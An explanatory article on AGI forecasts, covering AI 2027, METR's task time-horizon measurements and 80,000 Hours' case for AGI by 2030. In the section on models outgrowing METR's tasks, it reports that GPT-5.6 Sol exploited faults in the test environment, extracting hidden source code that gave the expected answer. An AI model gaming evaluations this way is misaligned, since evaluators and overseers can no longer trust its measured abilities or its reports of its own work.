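# Forecasting the arrival of artificial general intelligence: AI 2027, the case for AGI by 2030, and the biorisk timelines drawn from them

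## What an AGI forecast predicts and how to read one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most economically valuable intellectual work at least as well as people do. There is no agreed test for it, but researchers, AI companies, professional forecasters and prediction markets publish forecasts of when it will arrive. Governments and investors now follow these forecasts.

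Around 2020, the usual forecast for AGI was the middle of the century or later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, reports that the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a prediction, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The expected wait fell from about fifty years to about seven. A 2020 model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which started from the computing power of the human brain, gave a median of about 2050, and analysts who put newer data into models of this type get a date near 2030. A few people forecast earlier dates all along. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has given even odds of AGI by 2028 since 2001, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

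### One name for several events

These dates do not all refer to the same event. OpenAI defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*). Sarma and colleagues adopt a similar definition, then list seven others in use. One compares AI with the typical worker and another with the best expert in each field. Others require AI to pursue goals without instructions, automate AI research, or carry out new science from hypothesis to experiment. A psychologists' definition scores AI on ten mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning; GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. "Transformative AI" is defined only by whether the world has changed as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution, regardless of the machine's abilities.

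With so many definitions to choose from, people can look at the same systems and disagree about whether AGI is already here. OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its new model, Astra, might mark the arrival of AGI or bring it very near. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, asked veterans of the field what the term had come to mean. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google had argued in 2023 that language models already qualified because they could do things nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since before the companies adopted the term, said that a truly general system should not need to read the whole internet first. People disagree partly because breadth and skill are separate qualities. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were broad but not very good.

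Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. For all human occupations becoming fully automatable it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues put the 69 years between them down partly to deployment, since replacing labour takes more than inventing the machine. But the second question, as AI Futures Project quotes it, asks whether occupations could be automated, not whether employers have done it, and a machine that beats people at every task ought to be able to do every job. Much of the gap is probably a framing effect. Sarma and colleagues also slip on the definitions themselves, describing the survey's "high-level machine intelligence" in one place as beating humans at every task and in another as matching a typical human in most professions, which is a much lower bar. (Language models drafted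 most of their text, and RAND's researchers checked and revised it.)

The word is still useful. In his 2026 Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for the cloud, even though none of them will be able to say which step took them into it.

### The milestones in order

Forecasters who want an event they can date have mostly turned to targets narrower than AGI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, largely gave up the term AGI in its modelling and tracks a series of milestones instead. The table lists them from easiest to hardest, with the test for each. The test for the superhuman coder comes from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), and the others come from the group's December 2025 model.

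| Milestone | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | A company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Using 5% of the company's computing power, AI alone gets as much coding done as the human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman coder (SC) | AI does all the coding of a leading AI company faster and more cheaply than its best engineers | Using 5% of the computing power, the company can run 30 AI agents per human research engineer, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer |
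| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | AI passes the automated-coder test and also chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff in which everyone matches the top researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
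| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | In the same jobs, AI exceeds the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median professional |

The group's main milestone in April 2025 was the superhuman coder, which it replaced with the automated coder that December. The automated coder doesn't have to be as fast or as cheap to run, so forecasts made in 2025 for the superhuman coder are not directly comparable with forecasts made in 2026 for the automated coder. A forecaster who switched milestones would seem to expect faster progress even if their beliefs hadn't changed.

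To get from coding to research, an AI needs what the group calls research taste, the skill of knowing which experiments are worth running and how to interpret the results. The next step, from automated AI research to expert-level ability at everything else, is the weakest in the series. AI Futures Project describes its own conversion from research skill to general skill as very rough. When the group uses the term AGI in its later updates, it means TED-AI, which is considerably harder to reach than OpenAI's standard of "most economically valuable work".

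AI may become dangerous before the date a forecaster gives for AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that systems that meet none of the definitions above may still pose serious risks in biological research or cybersecurity.

### A capability can exist before anyone much uses it

Every milestone in the table concerns what AI can do, and most could be met inside one company. Sarma and colleagues distinguish reaching a capability from two later stages, when companies build it into widely used products and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 may both be right.

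How long the stages take is disputed. Productivity gains across American manufacturing arrived two to four decades after factories adopted electricity, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. This comparison somewhat overstates how fast AI is adopted, because signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory around a new source of power. Sarma and colleagues add that very capable AI might speed up its own adoption, which electricity could not do.

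A smaller delay also occurs at the start of the process, between a company having a model and the public seeing it. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed in 2025 that this delay was a little over a month, with a plausible range from about a week to six months. Their forecast is for the date the company has the model, so outsiders might not learn until later that it had come true.

### Mode, median and the long tail

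A careful forecast spreads probability over all the years in which the event might happen and leaves some for the possibility that it never does. People reduce this to a single year in different ways. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event has happened. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates by which that chance reaches 10% and 90%, and about one event in five should fall outside the range between them if the forecaster is well calibrated. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* explains that the ordinary average is undefined if there is any chance that AGI never arrives.

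AGI forecasts nearly always lean to one side. The event cannot happen earlier than today, but it could be delayed by decades, so the curve rises quickly to a peak and then trails off in a long tail to the right. Statisticians call this shape right-skewed, and in such a curve the median usually comes later than the mode. Take an invented forecast from early 2025:

| Period of arrival | Chance in that period | Chance by the end of it |
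|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% | 3% |
| 2026 | 10% | 13% |
| 2027 | 18% | 31% |
| 2028 | 13% | 44% |
| 2029 | 9% | 53% |
| 2030–2034 (no year above 7%) | 25% | 78% |
| 2035–2049 (no year above 3%) | 16% | 94% |
| 2050 or later, or never | 6% | 100% |

The forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year for the event, but puts the chance that it will not have happened by the end of that year at 69%. The median is 2029, the 10th percentile is 2026, and the 90th percentile is between 2035 and 2049.

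This is close to what happened with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a dated story in which superhuman coders arrive in 2027. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had a median of 2027 when the writing began. His co-author Eli Lifland recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this median had moved later by the time of publication, though everyone on the team still saw 2027 as at or near the most likely year. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

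Several newspapers later reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his prediction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that they compared the old mode with a new median, and in some cases mistook the output of a model running on Lifland's assumptions for Kokotajlo's own view. The criticism is fair, but Kokotajlo did move his median for AGI from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Measuring from the old mode makes the delay look a year longer.

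Under the copy of *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked why AI 2027 had not used 2029 or 2030, and found the choice of the most likely year a bit disingenuous. One of the scenario's co-authors replied that any year in the broad middle of the distribution was fine so long as they were open about it, and that moving a nearly finished draft by a year would have been a lot of work. Another commenter offered a better defence. Someone who expects a project to take six months may still write a step-by-step plan that takes four, because the other two months are for delays that nobody can name in advance. A detailed scenario likewise can include only the setbacks its authors thought of. That explains why a scenario tends to run early, but it does not make a title with a single year in it any less likely to mislead.

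A single year conveys little of a forecast, as Kokotajlo's later curve shows. His early 2026 forecast for TED-AI, as Ord describes it for Forethought, peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own forecast, for AI powerful enough to take over the world and to double the pace of science, has a median of 2038 and a range from three years away to a hundred. His curve is broader than Kokotajlo's but has much the same shape. Although the medians are eight years apart, both ranges include all of the 2030s and 2040s. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving at least two points on the curve instead of the 50% year alone, which would have prevented most of the confusion over *AI 2027*.

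It also helps to know whether a number is a model's output or a forecaster's own judgment. In April 2025, two models gave Lifland medians of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of the superhuman coder. His own median was 2030 because he suspected that the models left things out.

### "If nobody slows it down"

Many published dates are conditional. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no serious disruption to supply chains, and no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies on themselves. A conditional date will usually be earlier than an unconditional prediction. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 if development runs at full speed, sees a 25% chance of a deliberate slowdown, and thinks a slowdown would cut the chance of AGI by 2030 to 10%. The overall chance by 2030 is then 75% of 50% plus 25% of 10%, or 40%.

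Forecasters have not always been clear about whether their dates allow for slowdowns. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that its supporting notes had implied that they did, while some of its authors were assuming there would be none. Its forecasts now describe what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the new dates easier to interpret but harder to compare with the older ones. Because the forecasts now depend on that condition, a missed date will count much less against the forecaster if a government intervenes to slow development.

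### Where the dates come from

Nearly all forecast dates for AGI come from four kinds of method. Trend extrapolation extends a measured series, such as the length of the tasks that AI can complete, until it reaches a level that the forecaster treats as the milestone. Models of AI research simulate how computing power, human researchers and AI's own help combine to produce better AI, so their dates depend on how much AI speeds up the research. Expert surveys and prediction markets pool probabilities from many people. Scenarios describe one possible future in detail, so their writers have to make the parts fit together, and others can check the specific claims.

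None of the four has a track record on AGI itself, since no AGI forecast has yet come due in a way that everyone accepts. Different methods have all moved towards earlier dates, which gives Sarma and colleagues some comfort, but the methods are less independent than they say because forecasters read one another. According to the history that the AI Futures Project later published, Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing for their model. Lifland had moved his own median to 2032 two months earlier, partly because early versions of the same model gave shorter timelines than he expected. When a model, a scenario and two well-known forecasters point to similar years, their agreement may reflect the same piece of evidence.

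## The length of tasks AI can complete: the METR time-horizon trend

Much of the evidence that AGI forecasters share comes from one chart, made by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI model can complete half the time. The chart plots this length, which METR calls the model's time horizon, against the model's release date. The AI Futures Project, which builds its forecasts on the chart, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". METR itself claims much less for the chart than many people who repost it, who, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, take it to mean that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers.

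### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) starts with 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and getting a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

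METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt does not distort much. METR estimated the length of 21 tasks for which it had no usable human time. Each AI model tried each task about eight times, with tools such as a command line, and METR scored every attempt as a pass or a fail.

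Models pass short tasks more often than long ones. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to this decline:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, while h and β are the two numbers that METR adjusts until the curve fits the model's results. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

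80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With a 50% horizon (h) of 12 hours and a slope (β) of 1, the 80% horizon is 3 hours. With a shallower slope of 0.6, it is about 1.2 hours. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. To estimate error margins, METR randomly resamples the tasks and attempts thousands of times and refits the curve each time.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, which the model usually finishes several times faster. The model passes about half its attempts at tasks of that length overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 passed about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt,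 and had mixed results on the rest.

### From two seconds to a working week

When METR first published the trend in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper's first version put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, at about 50 minutes. A later version gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240, and added OpenAI's o3, whose 110-minute horizon was already above the long-run trend.

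In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at about seven months, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The change of tasks caused some of this speed-up. It lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend steeper without any new model. But the speed-up does not depend on the new tasks, because the doubling time since 2024 was already 109 days on the old ones.

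| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
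| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 (tested) | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours, if cheating counts as failure | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | – |

The rows from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 use the January estimates. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, lowering its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

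The last row comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by way of the press. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the working week and for a current doubling time of about 3.6 months. (The article also credits the original chart with a four-month doubling. The original headline was seven.)

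The trend of doubling every seven months has turned out much too slow. On that trend, a leading model's time horizon would have grown from 50 minutes in February 2025 to five or six hours in September 2026, about a seventh of a working week. Even doubling every four months would have brought it to only about 22 hours. METR measured Astra on a different set of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

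### When models outgrow the tasks

The Time Horizon 1.1 set contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of them. By February 2026, METR's progress report described the set as "nearly saturated". In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for the model's time horizon, which is so wide that its lower end falls below the estimate for Opus 4.6.

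Near the top of the range, small choices in the analysis can change the estimated time horizon a lot. Alexander Barry examined these choices in a March 2026 METR note, mostly using Opus 4.6, which had an estimated time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Excluding tasks that are publicly available online reduces this to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of four machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks.

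If Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have fallen to 9 hours, even though its performance would have been better. Occasional failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Barry also suspects that METR overestimates the length of its longest tasks. Correcting for that might lower the leading horizons by around 30%, though he cannot rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

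Cheating made the next measurement less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In its June 2026 evaluation, METR (2026) estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted such attempts as failures, 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. The table gives 11.3 hours because METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, but that figure is poor evidence that progress slowed between March and June.

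METR has since moved to longer tasks. In MirrorCode, a set of tasks it built with the research organisation Epoch AI, a model must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), current agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. The November update also added tasks far longer than the old ones and more open-ended work.

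### How far away is a month?

Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, about 167 hours, as a milestone because a new employee typically starts to be useful after about that long. Opus 4.6's time horizon in early February 2026 was 12 hours, the last figure below METR's 16-hour limit. Going from 12 hours to 167 requires 3.8 doublings, which would take about 27 months at seven months per doubling, or about 15 months at four.

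If instead the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the first three take 4, 3.6 and 3.2 months, and the whole increase takes about 13 months. The right-hand column below extends the same three assumptions to 125 years of work, or 250,000 hours, a length that some forecasters have used for the automated coder.

| Assumption | Reaches one month of work | Reaches 125 years of work |
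|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | April 2028 | June 2034 |
| Doubling every four months | May 2027 | November 2030 |
| First doubling takes four months, each later one 10% less | March 2027 | September 2028 |

Shortening the doubling time moves the nearer milestone by only two months, the difference between the last two rows, but it moves the distant one by more than two years. On the shortening path, the horizon becomes infinite in June 2029, because the doubling times of 4, 3.6, 3.2 and so on add up to only 40 months. If the starting figure of 12 hours is too high by a factor of two, every date on the constant paths moves later by only one doubling, or four to seven months.

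The four-month path passes 40 hours in September 2026, which fits the reported figure for Astra well. In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate, based on the seven-month trend, was that AI would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2029. They also noted that the 2024–2025 pace, then based on seven models, would bring this forward to around 2027. The milestone concerns software tasks at a 50% success rate, and they were explicit that reaching it is not the same as AGI.

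### Exponential, or faster?

METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic axis, where steady doubling makes a straight line. If each doubling is quicker than the last, the line bends upwards. In a METR note of January 2026, Thomas Kwa accepts a general argument that the line will eventually bend this way. The argument is that an AGI could do tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity.

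METR's data do not show when AI will reach a one-month time horizon. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's results, fitted four curves to models up to GPT-5.2, and all four matched the past about equally well. Steady doubling reached a one-month horizon in September 2028, two accelerating curves reached it in November 2027 and January 2028, and a curve that levels off almost never reached it. The reanalysis also tried a curve that rises to infinity on a particular date, but the data barely moved that date from where the starting assumptions had put it.

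In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested how well eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a finite date, predicted progress on four measures of AI capability. It fitted each curve to the early data for each measure and compared the curve's predictions with the results of later AI models, mainly over the following six months. It then repeated the process, adding one model at a time to the fitted data. This is a harder test than fitting past data, since a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly.

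Two of the four measures were METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch calculates the ECI with item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. Averaging raw scores would not work, because old benchmarks become too easy and few models have taken all of them. A model earns a high score by doing well on benchmarks that other capable models do poorly on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The points have no natural unit, so an ECI trend can show that progress sped up, but it cannot be read as hours of work without some conversion.

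The ECI, the METR horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks all showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines was the best predictor across the three, with one line for ordinary language models and one for the "reasoning" models that arrived in late 2024. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five submissions and no outside tools, and Epoch had just a year of data from before reasoning models, so acceleration would have been hard to detect.

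Epoch's result supports a single speed-up around 2024 better than it supports doubling times that keep shortening. Its two straight lines on a logarithmic chart represent two periods of exponential growth, the second faster than the first. Epoch adds that several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and that the three measures lean towards coding and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can train their models on the results.

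In 2026, progress appeared to speed up for a second time. On Anthropic's own version of the index (AECI), Claude Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher than Opus 4.6 had two months earlier, a gain that had previously taken around six months. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the jump into a time horizon of 87 hours and calculated that, if horizons then doubled every month, they would exceed 11,000 hours by the end of 2026. The essay described this as unlikely, and METR's November figure of about a working week has borne that out. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was already back on the older trend.

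Equal steps on the chart may also differ in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between late 2023 and early 2025, which probably exaggerates the speed-up in those years. The flat range cannot explain the later growth, nearly all of which was beyond it. The horizon doubled about every 3.2 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (one hour) and Opus 4.6 (twelve hours), or every four months using Barry's lower figure of about 7 hours for Opus 4.6.

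### Objections and METR's replies

METR usually answers complaints about wide error margins by saying that the slope is more reliable than any single point. If the task set happens to be easy for AI, every model's time horizon is overstated, but the slope stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, supports this. It carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The analysis could not rule out that METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which would affect the slope.

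Others object to the 50% success rate, since few employers would keep someone who failed half the time. Kwa agrees that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating. But measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves, and METR has 228 in total. The 80% horizon is also in dispute. The reanalysis argued that METR's figures for it were about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty and the hard ones lower the average. METR's researchers replied that their curve already accounts for this variation, and Barry's own model gave 80% horizons twice as high as the published ones. The 80% figures are less settled than the 50% ones, though the reanalysis estimated that the difference moves forecast dates by only about a year.

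The restriction to software is a bigger problem for anyone forecasting AGI. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer by sight. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed greatly in length. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

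The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with complete instructions, automatic scoring and nobody else involved. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness and found that models did worse on the messier ones, but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. In their test using real changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the AI results matched the contractors' times. So a two-hour horizon means work that takes a newcomer two hours. Passing a test is also easier than doing the job. One study listed in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests.

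Automatic scoring is also a problem, because companies can train on anything a computer can grade. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range where progress happened in 2025, and that most were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, the kind companies train on for their own reasons. Passing one or two more of these tasks would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Kwa largely concedes this, and says it would be hard for METR to avoid overestimating real-world ability, because its tasks would have to be more realistic than those in the companies' own training sets.

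For its November update, METR tested models on work that is harder to grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Time horizons do not measure the ability to choose what to test, which is close to the research taste that the AI Futures Project requires of its superhuman AI researcher.

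## The 80,000 Hours case for AGI by 2030

In March 2025, the month METR published its trend, Benjamin Todd used it in a broader argument that AGI could arrive by 2030. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, and he wrote for readers with no background in AI. In 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which he updated in October 2026, he looked behind the charts at what had been making AI better and how long it could continue. The argument has four steps:

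1. Four techniques have driven recent progress, and all of them should keep working until at least 2028.
2. If they do, then by 2028 AI will reason better than people, have expert knowledge of every field and complete projects of several weeks on its own. That might be enough to speed up AI research.
3. The techniques need more and more computing power and researchers, and neither supply can keep growing at its present rate much past 2030.
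4. So either AI becomes good enough by about 2030 to sustain its own progress, or progress slows.

In 2025, Todd put the two outcomes at roughly 50:50 and said his estimate could be anywhere from 30% to 80% depending on the day. He held more firmly that anyone who gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving before 2030 was overconfident.

He has since made his definition of AGI stricter, so the question in the title is now about a harder milestone. In 2025 he meant AI that matches or outperforms humans on most cognitive tasks. In the October 2026 version, he means AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans.

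### Four ways to improve a model

Companies build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they feed text into a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the network predicts the next word. An algorithm compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next one. After trillions of words, the result is a base model. More computation allows more parameters and more text, and test scores have risen fairly steadily with each tenfold increase in computation. Researchers had published this "scaling law" by 2020, so GPT-4 did not surprise people who had read their papers.

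Reinforcement learning teaches the base model to reason. Developers give it a problem with a checkable answer, such as a maths puzzle, and have it write out its reasoning. If the answer is right, training makes that kind of reasoning more likely. This hardly worked before 2023, because models made so many mistakes that they rarely reached a right answer to reinforce. In 2024 it began to work very well. GPT-4 had done little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. OpenAI then applied reinforcement learning to a later model, GPT-4o, to make o1, which scored 70%, about as well as people with PhDs. The correct solutions also serve as training data for the next model, which helps when a company runs short of text from the internet.

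Todd expected a lot from reinforcement learning in 2025 because companies were spending so little on it. The Chinese company DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on computation for this stage of training its R1 model, and richer companies could afford a thousand times as much. By October 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning had gone from a tiny fraction of training compute to more than half. From now on it can grow only as fast as total training compute. This may be the most important change in the updated article, which covers it in only three sentences.

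A finished model can also use more computation on each question. GPT-4o could usefully think for the equivalent of about a minute of human thought, and o1 for about an hour. Companies can run a model on the same problem hundreds of times and take the most common answer. In September 2026, OpenAI's models wrote more than 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) when they solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. 80,000 Hours assumes that a person thinks at 300 tokens a minute, so this is equivalent to over 600 years of nonstop thought, which the article rounds up to a thousand. A company can then train a new model to give such answers immediately, let that model think for longer, and repeat. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at the board game Go in much this way.

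Scaffolding is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it a memory and tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model makes a plan and uses a tool, the scaffolding stores the result in memory, and the model revises its plan, repeating the cycle until it reaches the goal or gives up. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time, while one that is right 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time. This calculation assumes that any mistake ruins the task, so it underestimates agents that can notice and fix their errors, but it shows why greater reliability can make agents useful quite suddenly. Todd called agents the most uncertain of the four drivers in 2025, when they worked "a bit". By early 2026 many software engineers had come to rely on them.

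He also expects at least one new technique by 2030, since one has appeared every year or two. Only a handful of cases support this pattern, but it has a plausible cause, because researchers look for new methods when the old ones stop producing gains.

### Computing power and research labour

All four techniques depend on computing power and on people who find better ways to use it. Todd's growth rates for 2025 were these:

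- **Training compute** for leading models grew a little over fourfold a year. Spending grew 2.5 times, chips became 1.3 times as powerful, and better matching of chips to AI work added another factor of 1.3.
- **Algorithmic efficiency** grew about threefold a year, since the computation needed for a given level of performance fell tenfold every two years.

Multiplying four by three gives twelvefold growth a year in effective compute. At that rate, effective compute would take just over five years to grow 300,000-fold, the increase Todd estimates between GPT-2 and GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a second increase of that size would come in 2028. It would require about 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute, at a cost that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had projected to be about $10 billion.

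The twelvefold figure assumes that efficiency gains carry over to much larger models. Some techniques save computation only on small models, so a long extrapolation of effective compute is less reliable than one of training compute alone.

Research labour has also grown quickly. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and the number of machine-learning papers doubled about every two years. Todd argues that progress needs this growth because each discovery makes the next one harder, so a constant workforce would produce ever slower gains.

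### Extending the trends to 2028

With the inputs secure until 2028, Todd extended the measured trends. In March 2025, he used METR's seven-month doubling time to project that AI would complete tasks of several weeks by the end of 2028. In the updated article, he starts from three-hour tasks at 80% reliability in September 2026 and projects tasks of about a month in 2028 and several years a year or two later. The starting point is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that estimates of this kind are 33 times as long as the time horizon OpenAI finds in its own research work. If time horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 would delay each milestone by about 20 months.

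Todd expects AI research to be one of the first jobs that AI transforms, because the work is all on computers, AI researchers understand it better than any other job, and nobody outside their company has to agree to the change. In 2025 he also cited evidence from another science, a paper reporting that an AI tool made top materials scientists about 80% more productive. MIT has since said that it has no confidence in the paper's data, and the updated article omits the paper.

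The update adds an extrapolation of revenue. Leading AI companies were earning about $100 billion a year in autumn 2026. If that triples every year, it will reach $10 trillion in about four years, and Todd thinks earning that much would take something close to AGI. AI Futures Project tried the same method in 2025 with a threshold of $100 trillion and got the end of 2031. At a tripling rate, the higher threshold adds about two years, and no one knows how much AGI would earn. The group also called the method a little silly, since every fast-growing technology industry so far has levelled off.

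### Money, chips, power and people

The 2030 deadline comes mostly from supply constraints. In 2025, Todd predicted that growth in computing power would slow between 2028 and 2032, and there are now figures to compare with that prediction.

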